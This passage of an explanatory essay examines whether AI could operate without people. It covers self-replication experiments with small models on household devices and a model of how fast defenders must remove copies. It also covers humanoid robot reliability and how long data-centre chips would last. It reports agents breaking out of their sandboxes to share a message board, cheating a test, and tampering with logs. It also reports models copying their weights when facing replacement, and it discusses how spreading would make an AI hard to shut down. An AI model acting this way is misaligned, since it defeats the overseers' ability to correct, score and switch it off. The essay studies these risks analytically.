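This version of Gemma 4 also had an advantage over other models of its size because it uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token. Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful self-copier in Palisade's tests, uses all 27 billion of its weights, so it would probably run several times more slowly on the same machines.

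A second experiment tested whether a small model could prepare unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion weights, got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of device. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), the model it installed was Llama 3.1-8B, so this was again one model installing another. Advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, made no measurable difference, but when each generation left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights never changed, so the improvement came from the notes, a kind of inheritance that cells don't have.

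The third experiment came closest to self-replication. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and put a worm on one of them. It had to find the others, copy itself to each one and get a model running there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the full cycle. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

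Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that the small models would take 28 to 51 hours (Qwen3.5-9B) or 71 to 150 hours (Gemma 4) to prepare new devices. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double only every few days because this preparation would take so long.

### The critics

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the headline. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the ..."

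Zhou and Freeman had stated most of these limits themselves. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), they said that the missing login makes the result an upper bound on real-world success, and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

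The most serious of these objections is that the model ran on a separate server. GLM-5.2's weights never left that server, so switching it off would have stopped the whole operation. The model controlled eight machines remotely, and none of them could have run it. Judging by this experiment alone, Kurtzer is right that nothing replicated itself in the full sense.

The objection doesn't rule out self-replication in general, though. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model by Zhou and Freeman's definition, had copied its own weights through three machines in a row, with no outside server directing it, five months before the objection appeared. But it had powerful chips to run on and suitable targets. None of these studies has demonstrated a model that runs on household devices and uses only those devices to spread to more of them.

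Many household devices have poor security and are rarely updated by their owners, so testing on undefended machines is less unrealistic than it seems. But a test network in which every machine is vulnerable still overstates the speed of spread, because a real worm would spend much of its time on machines it couldn't enter. Each failed attempt would be slow for a model that needs 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens.

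The timing of Anthropic's warning depends on a forecast by Zhou and Freeman. They roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. With a few weeks of the year left, it is unclear whether any has. The very smallest models are probably much further from matching it. Saxton ran a model with a billion weights on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, about as much as one television box has, and gave it three devices to control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. This was one evening's test of one model, but a worm that made up targets in the same way would not spread far.

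### Would a model copy itself without being told to?

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the agent to copy a model. Air and colleagues distinguish between whether a model can copy itself if it tries (capability) and whether it will try (propensity). They measured only capability, but they cite two earlier studies of propensity. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational pressure. In the other, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Both studies put the models in artificial situations, so the frequencies are weak evidence of how often models would try this in ordinary use.

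The closest thing to evidence from outside such studies is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that were supposed to be working on a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days.

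Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports about 1,200 agents. They ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart, but between 7 and 13 July they shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task in the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the cheats past the scoring system, and tried to tamper with logs.

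The incident does not show that a copy of any model survived on its own. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and they were trying to get a better score, which does not require leaving a copy anywhere. But the incident weakens one reassurance readers might take from the critics, that agents only break into other computers when someone tells them to. These agents did so because it was useful toward that goal. An agent with a long task might copy itself for a similar reason, such as to keep working after its session ends, without any drive to survive.

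### How fast defenders would have to be

If a language model did start to spread, its success would depend on whether it copied itself faster than defenders removed the copies. Zhou and Freeman's doubling time of days is slow enough that defenders could keep up, and a simple mathematical model shows how fast they would need to be.

Suppose the population doubles every 3 days. Its continuous growth rate g satisfies e^(3g) = 2, so

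g = ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.231 per day,

or about 23% a day. (Compounding makes this 26% more copies after a full day.) Now suppose defenders remove copies at a rate r, also measured continuously. After t days, a population that started at N₀ has grown or shrunk to

N(t) = N₀ × e^((g − r)t).

If r is larger than g, the population shrinks. The table shows what happens to 100 copies in 30 days.

| Removal rate per day | Average survival of a copy | Copies after 30 days |
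|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 102,400 |
| 10% | 10 days | about 5,100 |
| 20% | 5 days | about 250 |
| 23.1% | 4.3 days | 100 |
| 30% | 3.3 days | about 13 |

In the middle column, copies die out unless they last longer than 4.3 days on average. For any doubling time T, the break-even survival time is T / ln 2, or about 1.44 T. If we take Red Code's range of 71 to 150 hours for Gemma 4 as the doubling time, defenders would have between four and nine days to find and clean a typical device. If copies doubled every 54 minutes, as in Palisade's chain, defenders would have about 77 minutes, and only automatic defences could work that fast.

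Patching slows the growth itself. If only a share s of the machines that a copy tries are still vulnerable, growth falls to roughly s × g, and the population shrinks once s × g is less than r. With r at 10% a day, bringing s below 43% is enough. Defenders can therefore shrink the population without securing every television box, as long as they secure enough that most of the copies' attempts fail.

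Removing every copy is harder. In the last row of the table, 13 copies remain after a month of effective defense. If defenders stopped there, those 13 could grow to about 13,000 in the following month. Someone could also release the worm again, since the weights are public. Anthropic therefore recommends making systems harder to infect while also preparing "to deal with a world where they are here to stay," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

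The harm in that world would depend on what the copies could do, and on television boxes they could do very little. A million captured boxes, in groups of 15, would run about 67,000 copies of Gemma 4, which together would produce about 26,000 tokens a second. A few data-centre chips serving many users at once could probably produce as much. The copies also couldn't combine their speed on one problem, because each would still need 43 minutes to produce 1,000 tokens. Such a population would be a nuisance and very hard to remove, and criminals could find uses for it, but it would be a poor base for a takeover unless its copies could get onto much better machines.

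### Other people's computers

Even with better machines, the hardware would still come from outside the system. Palisade's agents copied themselves to chips that the researchers had rented from commercial providers, and Zhou and Freeman bought their television boxes for $55 each. These systems have zero hardware closure, because each copy gets everything except information from outside.

Zero closure limits the population to the number of suitable computers that people have built and keep plugged in, however good the models become at copying. Even if nobody tries to remove it, a copy on a home computer lasts only until the household unplugs or replaces the computer or stops paying for electricity.

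Copying makes an AI much harder to switch off. A company can shut down a model in its own data centre, but nobody can shut down devices in ten thousand homes at once. An AI that could copy itself well might therefore escape control long before it could survive without people. To become independent of them, it would need to act on the physical world, most obviously with robots.

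## Humanoid robots at work

A humanoid robot has arms, hands and usually legs, so in principle it can use the same doors, tools and machines as a person. If AI had to take over physical work from people, humanoids could start in existing factories as they are. In 2025 and 2026, several car and electronics makers tried them on working production lines. The robots can now do some narrow jobs for days at a time, but it is much less clear how long their bodies last, because companies publish very little about what breaks.

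### Sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (10 November 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of the model at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time. A second model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

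It is hard to know how reliable that number is. According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), DeepMind did not disclose how long the robots worked, how many attempts they made or how fast the line ran. If the 96% came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be 95 to 97%. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counts as one task. If a task is a whole kit of ten brackets, a 96% success rate means the robot handles each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

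People helped prepare the robots before the trial began. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training improved the model's performance a lot, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line. A few weeks is still a short time to prepare a robot for a new job. Gasgoo describes the project as a proof of concept.

### What a success rate means over a shift

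A success rate of 96% sounds close to perfect, but a factory robot repeats its task hundreds of times a day. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. For 20 tasks at 96%,

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44,

so the robot gets through all 20 only 44% of the time. The table extends this to a shift of 500 tasks, roughly one a minute for eight hours.

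| Success rate per task | Chance of 20 successes in a row | Average failures in 500 tasks | Chance of a shift with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 50 | practically zero |
| 96% | 44% | 20 | practically zero |
| 99% | 82% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.05 | 95% |

Real failures tend to cluster. A badly placed bin can spoil ten picks in a row without affecting the rest of the shift, so a shift with no failures is more likely than the table suggests. Some failures are also much more serious than others. A robot that drops a bracket can pick up another, but a jammed part may stop the line until somebody clears it.

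The website Live in the Future assumes that a person needs two minutes to notice and correct each failure on a line that runs at one task a minute. On those assumptions, a robot with a 96% success rate needs nearly five minutes of human attention an hour, so one person could look after at most 12 robots, or 50 if the success rate were 99%. For a company, this is a large saving in labour. For an AI that had to manage without people, even the 99% robots would be a problem unless they could correct their own or each other's failures.

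### Longer deployments

The longest deployment with published hours was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers 11 months of work by the company's second-generation humanoid, Figure 02. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and bins and placed them on a fixture for other robots to weld, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. BMW Group gives about the same totals.

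That is about 125 full shifts, or 52 days around the clock. Each cycle used three parts, so the robot completed roughly 30,000 cycles, averaging one every two and a half minutes, while the job required a cycle of 84 seconds. Figure doesn't explain how it counts running time, so the difference may just be time the robot spent waiting for the line.

Figure also aimed for more than 99% of cycles to be loaded correctly in each shift, with no human interventions. Assembly Magazine says the company shared no data on how well the robots met these goals. It reports only "minimal hardware failures", most often in the forearm, where wiring, electronics and joints share a tight space and heat is a problem. Without the number of failures, or the number of robots that shared the 1,250 hours, outsiders cannot work out how long a Figure 02 runs before it breaks.

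Figure simplified the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03, and withdrew the whole Figure 02 fleet. Although data from the trial are missing, it evidently went well enough that BMW Group plans to use Figure 03 at the same plant to put parts in order for assembly.

The best published reliability figures come from China. IIoT World reports that AgiBot's G2 robot loads tablets into test stations at a Longcheer Technology factory in Nanchang with a success rate above 99.9%. It handles about 3,000 tablets a shift, so it should fail no more than about three times per shift. The robot has run for more than 140 hours without stopping, and downtime is below 4%, or less than an hour a day. The job suits a robot unusually well because the tablets are identical and go into the same kind of slot. The figures are AgiBot's own, but they show that humanoids can exceed a 96% success rate.

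Headlines about such trials can overstate what the robots did. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that a wheeled humanoid, the HMND 01 Alpha, moved containers autonomously for more than eight hours. Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* lists more than eight hours of uptime, but only "more than 30 minutes" of continuous autonomy. A robot with that uptime could still need human help every half-hour.

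| Robot and place | Job | Published running time | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW, Spartanburg | loading sheet metal | over 1,250 hours in 11 months | none |
| AgiBot G2, Longcheer, Nanchang | loading tablets into testers | over 140 hours without a stop | above 99.9% |
| Apollo 2, Mercedes-Benz, two plants | sorting metal brackets | none | 96% |
| HMND 01 Alpha, Siemens, Erlangen | moving containers | two weeks on site | above 90% |
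| Xiaomi humanoids, Beijing | fitting nuts | 3 hours | 90.2% |

The Xiaomi entry comes from New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. Two robots fitted nuts on Xiaomi's own car assembly line and had 76 seconds for each cycle. That allows about 140 cycles in three hours, about 14 of which would have failed.

Battery life is another limit. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, and suggests battery packs that can be swapped within minutes. This is one of the easier limits to remove, and a robot could probably learn to change the pack itself.

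### How many there are, and how long they last

Production figures for humanoid robots are incomplete. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Tesla's investors had waited a year and a half for the company to say how many Optimus robots it had built. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra uses a rough figure of 10,000 humanoids a year worldwide, but says the number could be in the thousands or the tens of thousands.

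The number of robots at work depends as much on how long each one lasts as on how many the factories make. If factories steadily produce P robots a year and each lasts L years on average, the population levels off at P × L. At 10,000 a year, it would level off at 30,000 if robots lasted three years and at 300,000 if they lasted 30, about as long as a person's working life. None of the deployments above has gone on long enough to show which lifespan is more realistic. Figure withdrew its robots from BMW after 11 months because a newer model was ready, so the withdrawal gives little indication of how much longer they could have worked.

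### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, doubts that today's humanoids will acquire human dexterity. According to Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation between Cotra and Lee, he argues that human touch is so rich that engineers do not yet have the sensors to record the signals that guide a person's hands. Modern robots learn from recorded examples, so if the recordings leave out what the fingers feel, the robots cannot learn the part of the skill that depends on it. More video would not help, because video does not record touch.

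Lee gives the everyday example of picking something up without crushing it, which takes exactly the right amount of force. Dancing looks harder but is easier for a robot, because it mostly involves physics that engineers can calculate.

Collier also gives the usual reply, that a robot may not need to sense the world the way people do. A car's camera can't do everything a human eye does, so many self-driving cars add radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Similarly, a robot hand could combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared and other sensors. The comparison is a little too favorable, since lidar measures distance directly, while an infrared sensor can only help a robot estimate how hard it is squeezing. But that estimate may be accurate enough for most jobs.

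Recent results support the reply more than they support Brooks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with vision and simple grippers. He had assumed that putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. He then visited Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots did both using only cameras, after training on more video demonstrations.

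One set of results still fits Brooks's argument well. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the success rates of DeepMind's previous robot model, from July 2026, on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The hand, the bulb and the model were presumably the same in both tasks, so the fingers could grip and turn the bulb. But screwing a bulb in also requires lining up the thread. People do this largely by feel, and a camera cannot see the thread once the bulb is in the socket.

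This suggests a narrower version of Brooks's claim, that touch is hard to replace when the point of contact is out of sight. Many repairs are like that. A technician who reaches behind a rack to push in a plug often cannot see the plug, and knows from the click that it is in.

### Hands or software

A new model could make existing robots far more useful within days if they fail mainly because of bad software, but if the main problem is their bodies, someone has to design and manufacture better ones first. Cotra leans towards software as the larger bottleneck, while Lee thinks the bodies themselves fall well short of a human's.

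The way robots learn is some evidence for Cotra. The designer in *Scientific American* explains that someone first operates the robot remotely, performing the task hundreds of times, and a model then trains on the recordings. Before a robot learns a task this way, a person has already done it with the robot's own hands and cameras, so the body was good enough and the robot lacked a controller. This evidence doesn't cover tasks that the remote operator could not do either, which is where limits in the hands would show up.

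Another way to separate the two is to keep the body and change the software. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, did this with a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. The robot's success rate varied widely depending on how the software controlled its arms. On a test that required picking out the right object, a conventional control program succeeded 30% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, succeeded 90% of the time when it worked from the camera images. GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test in which it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words.

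Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same thing on a larger scale. It combines many robot benchmarks into one index that compares each control system with an older model called π0. The best system's score rose more than ninefold between August and November 2026, after rising only 2.4-fold in the year before that. Robot bodies cannot have improved that much in three months, so nearly all of the gain must have come from software. General language models now hold the top two places. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

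Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Motors in a simulation do not wear out and batteries do not run down, so neither problem could explain a model's failures. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

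The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

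The pattern makes sense for a system that reasons better than it handles objects. Piano keys and abacus beads stay where they are, while a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Three fingers may also be too few for laundry, though simulation can't show whether they are. But the conveyor result is encouraging for repair, because much mechanical work involves fitting a part into a known place.

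In another simulated test, the robot's problem was in the software. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a language model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. Once the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. All four language models in this test still did worse than a specialised robot model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Anthropic's tests had similarly shown that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, and did much better when they supervised a controller already trained for that body.

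Software therefore looks like the larger limit for most tasks that robots fail at today. It is also improving much faster than hardware, so hardware may soon become the larger limit. A model good enough to use every capability of today's robot hands would show which jobs those hands cannot do.

### When robots break

Even a robot with good hands and a good model won't be useful for long if its body wears out. Lee argues that no company would find a robot worth buying if it had to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow had worn down. But an AI that had to manage without people would only need its robots to do more work than it takes to keep them running.

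Suppose a robot runs for T = 168 hours, one week, before it fails, and another robot needs R = 8 hours to fix it. For every 168 hours of work, the fleet spends 8 on repair, or about 5%. The broken robots are also idle while they wait on the bench. Each robot spends R/(T + R) of its time broken, and occupies another robot for just as long, so the share of the fleet left for other work is

1 − 2R/(T + R) = 1 − 16/176 ≈ 91%.

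Even very fragile robots could therefore keep each other going if they were good at repairs, but they might not be. If a repair has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 96% of the time, only 44% of attempts succeed, and the average repair takes 18 hours because the robot has to start again so often. At 90% per step, the average repair takes about 66 hours.

| Hours between failures | Robot hours per repair | Fleet repairing | Fleet broken | Fleet left for other work |
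|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98% |
| 168 | 8 | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| 168 | 18 | 10% | 10% | 81% |
| 168 | 66 | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| 24 | 8 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

These figures assume that robots can repair each other and that a failed repair does no further harm. None of the deployment reports mentions one robot repairing another, and a tightly packed forearm like Figure 02's would be a difficult first repair. A robot that strips a screw or tears a cable would leave the other robot worse off, and enough such accidents would shrink the fleet.

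The clearest demonstration of robots rebuilding themselves is still Columbia University's "robot metabolism" work, which the university publicised in 2025. A robot replaced a dead magnetic bar with a new one, using ready-made parts while a person controlled it. The experiment avoided most of what makes repair difficult, because the bar attaches with magnets rather than screws and nobody has to open it to find the fault.

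It does show the value of a body made from a few kinds of interchangeable parts. A humanoid built that way would probably be heavier and clumsier than Figure 03, but another robot could fix it by swapping a whole forearm without touching the electronics inside. Companies have had little reason to accept that trade-off while human technicians are available to do repairs.

Spare parts are a harder problem than labour. If one motor a week fails in Lee's robot, it needs 52 a year, nearly two complete sets for a body with 29 joints like the G1's. A fleet of 10,000 would need 520,000 motors a year, and the machines that make them also need maintenance, which raises the problem of closure again.

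Without new motors, the robots could take parts from one another, as Columbia's robots did. Each scrapped robot would supply at most 28 working motors, so the fleet would have to scrap one robot in 29 every week to keep the rest running. Even if every motor fitted every joint, half the fleet would be gone in about 20 weeks.

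## A data centre with no people left to run it

Suppose every person on Earth vanished today and left the machines running. Each failure that followed would reveal a job people had been doing, so imagining these failures helps show what AI depends on.

The AI models would still be running at first. Even if they controlled every computer they could reach, and so could restart servers and work any networked valve or switch, they would have almost no way to make physical repairs. Today's humanoid robots can sort brackets and load tablets, but those skills are little help in fixing a broken pump.

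### The first days

The electricity supply would probably fail first. A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its users draw, second by second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, and human operators deal with large ones by starting power stations or cutting off customers. When a freeze shut down many Texas power stations in February 2021, operators cut off millions of homes and businesses. The grid company later said the system had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds away from a total collapse.

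Power stations also need people to keep them fuelled. A gas station burns gas as it arrives, so it depends on wells and pipelines that crews maintain. A coal station has weeks of fuel stockpiled on site, but people drive the bulldozers that push it onto the conveyor. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, but it shuts itself down if it detects a serious fault or loses its connection to the grid. Hydroelectric dams would probably last longest.

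In 2025, a commenter debating a similar scenario with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expected grids to collapse within days and AI to lose all power within two weeks. That seems about right for a large grid that nobody is running. An AI in charge of the control rooms might keep its power for longer by cutting off every city and using a few dams to supply a few data centres, but only until a storm brought down a line.

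A data centre that loses grid power switches to batteries, which last a few minutes, while its diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel, and many sites keep enough for two or three days. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses 25,000 litres an hour. Two days' supply is 1.2 million litres, and after that the site needs another road tanker of diesel about every hour and a half.

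An AI that predicted this could make the fuel last much longer by switching off 99% of the chips, though it would have far less computing power. At one megawatt, the same 1.2 million litres would last about 200 days instead of two. Diesel generators need fresh oil every few hundred hours, which an AI without hands couldn't change, but a site of this size has dozens of generators, and the AI could switch to the next one each time.

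Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling systems that remove it run on the same power supply. Many large sites also evaporate water for cooling, and the local water supply would fail soon after the grid. In July 2022, when the temperature in London passed 40°C, cooling systems failed at data centres used by Google and Oracle, and both companies had to shut machines down.

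With staff on hand, cooling rarely stops the work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unplanned interruptions to a training job at Meta that ran on about 32,000 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The cooling system caused two of the interruptions. Without staff, small leaks and clogged filters would add up. But a chip that overheats normally switches itself off before it is damaged, and a hall built to remove 100 megawatts of heat should cope easily with one megawatt.

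### What fails inside the racks

Even if the power stayed on, parts would fail every day. The Meta job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day in total if each server held eight GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' fast memory caused 23% of the interruptions, network switches and cables 5%, and solid-state disks 4%. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes.

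Failures disrupt training badly because the chips work in step. The usual method stops all of them after each failure and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which would leave 100,000 GPUs doing useful work only 44% of the time. A new method that restarts only the affected group raises this to 80%. A model answering questions or making plans runs on far fewer chips, so one failure interrupts much less work.

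Software already does much of the diagnosis. When the Meta team deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, its tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. The hardest cases were chips that gave wrong answers without reporting an error. Seven machines with such faults caused 37 interruptions, and engineers spent between several hours and several days investigating each one. One fault showed up as 32 bad values in a model with 2 trillion. These investigations consist of analysing data, so a capable AI could probably take them over.

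When Meta's automation finds a bad server, it replaces it in the job with a standby, and the bad server waits for a technician. It is unclear how often the server needs one. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites figures showing that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

Some of the remaining failures can be fixed with a command. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. Several common faults required staff to reset a GPU or reboot its server. One memory fault went on for 17 days because nobody was monitoring it. An AI with an administrator's password could do most of these resets, and it would keep checking for faults. But it could not fix a GPU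 that had lost its connection because a contact had worked loose. Delta had 31 errors in which a GPU lost its connection, often for that reason.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a worse figure from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failures at a rate of 2 to 5% a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. Without repairs, a cluster would lose 22 to 46% of its hardware in the first year.

### Do chips last for years or decades?

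Estimates of how long a GPU lasts range from one year to decades. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts it at about 5 to 7 years. Byrnes says that GPUs reportedly last for decades. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives one to three years, quoting an unnamed architect at Google's parent company. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that quotation to a screenshot on social media, apparently from a paid interview, where experts have a reason to sound certain.

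Estimates of how long AI hardware lasts differ partly because some measure its economic value rather than its physical life. Fortune (2026) reports an argument that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. That matters to a company paying off a loan, but an AI with no way to get new chips would keep using the old ones for as long as they worked. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes an estimate that the chips physically last five to ten years.

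The best-known failure rate, 9% a year, comes from an earlier Meta training run. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory caused 72, which makes 220. Scaled up to a year, that is

220/16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 9%.

Suppose that 9% of the surviving chips really did die each year and nobody replaced them. A data centre that started with N₀ chips would have

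N(t) = N₀ × 0.91^t

left after t years. Half would be gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years, close to the top of AI Impacts' range.

But most of those 220 chips did not fail permanently. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) points out that Meta counted interrupted jobs, and that most GPU memory errors go away after a restart. On Delta, staff replaced only six cards during the periods he cites, a rate of 0.36% a year for the older A100 chips and 0.82% for H100s. The H100 figure must be based on about two cards, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Zeoli also reports that cloud companies have retired several types of GPU at seven to nine years old, never because the chips had stopped working.

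The longest record that includes large numbers of failures is from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019, and it supports both sides. At first Titan lost about one GPU a week. Failures climbed from 2015, and at the worst point it was losing an average of 12 servers a day. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the cause was a manufacturing fault on the card rather than in the chip, and that heat was the main trigger. Nvidia no longer made the part, but the laboratory eventually got replacements, some of them newly made, and by July 2017 it had replaced 9,500 of the 18,688 GPUs.

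*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,220 failures among 19,319 of Titan's older GPUs, many after around three and a half years. Thousands of identical cards can share a flaw and fail within months of each other, which a constant failure rate of 9% a year does not reflect. An AI that had lost its suppliers could not order a corrected version.

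Titan's GPUs also lasted longer where they ran cooler. Cold air entered the cabinets at the bottom, so the lowest GPUs ran coolest. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of data and found that reliability depended strongly on heat removal. *SSH-Net* (2026) also finds that GPUs in the top section of a cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that, within the bottom section, over 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions were still working after six years, compared with a little over 60% in the warmest.

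| Basis for the rate | Chips lost per year | Half gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's interruptions, counted as deaths | 9% | 7.3 years | 39% | 15% |
| Titan, bottom section, warmest positions | about 8% | 8 years | 43% | 18% |
| Titan, bottom section, coolest positions | under 2% | 40 years | 84% | 70% |
| H100 replacements on Delta | 0.8% | 84 years | 92% | 85% |

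The lower rows extrapolate far beyond a few years of data, and chips surely wear out faster as they age. Still, Byrnes's "decades" looks reasonable for chips that run cool, and 5 to 7 years is too pessimistic for most of them.

Spare chips would make the supply last even longer. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, runs half of them and keeps the rest switched off. At a failure rate of 9% a year, 4,500 of the running chips fail each year, so the spares last 11 years before the number running starts to fall. If cooler running cut the failure rate to 3%, they would last 33 years, assuming that chips don't decay in storage. The spares are already in the racks, so they can be switched on without a robot.

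Keeping spares adds little to the total amount of computing, but it spreads the work over more years, which suits an AI that is waiting for slow physical jobs to finish. The parts around the chips are the weak point. A failed power supply or coolant pump can shut down a server with eight working GPUs, and somebody then has to open the case to repair it.

### Where new chips come from

Even well-treated chips eventually fail, and making new ones is a much bigger job than keeping a data centre running. Manufacturers start with sand and rock, which they refine into silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. They melt this silicon in crucibles made of very pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. They then pull a single large crystal from the melt and slice it into wafers 30 centimetres across.

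A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits on each wafer in layers. Lithography machines print the pattern for each layer with light. For the finest patterns they use extreme ultraviolet light, which they make by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the extreme ultraviolet machines, and each has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Between printing steps, other machines coat, etch and heat the wafer. Each wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the stacked memory beside them comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one.

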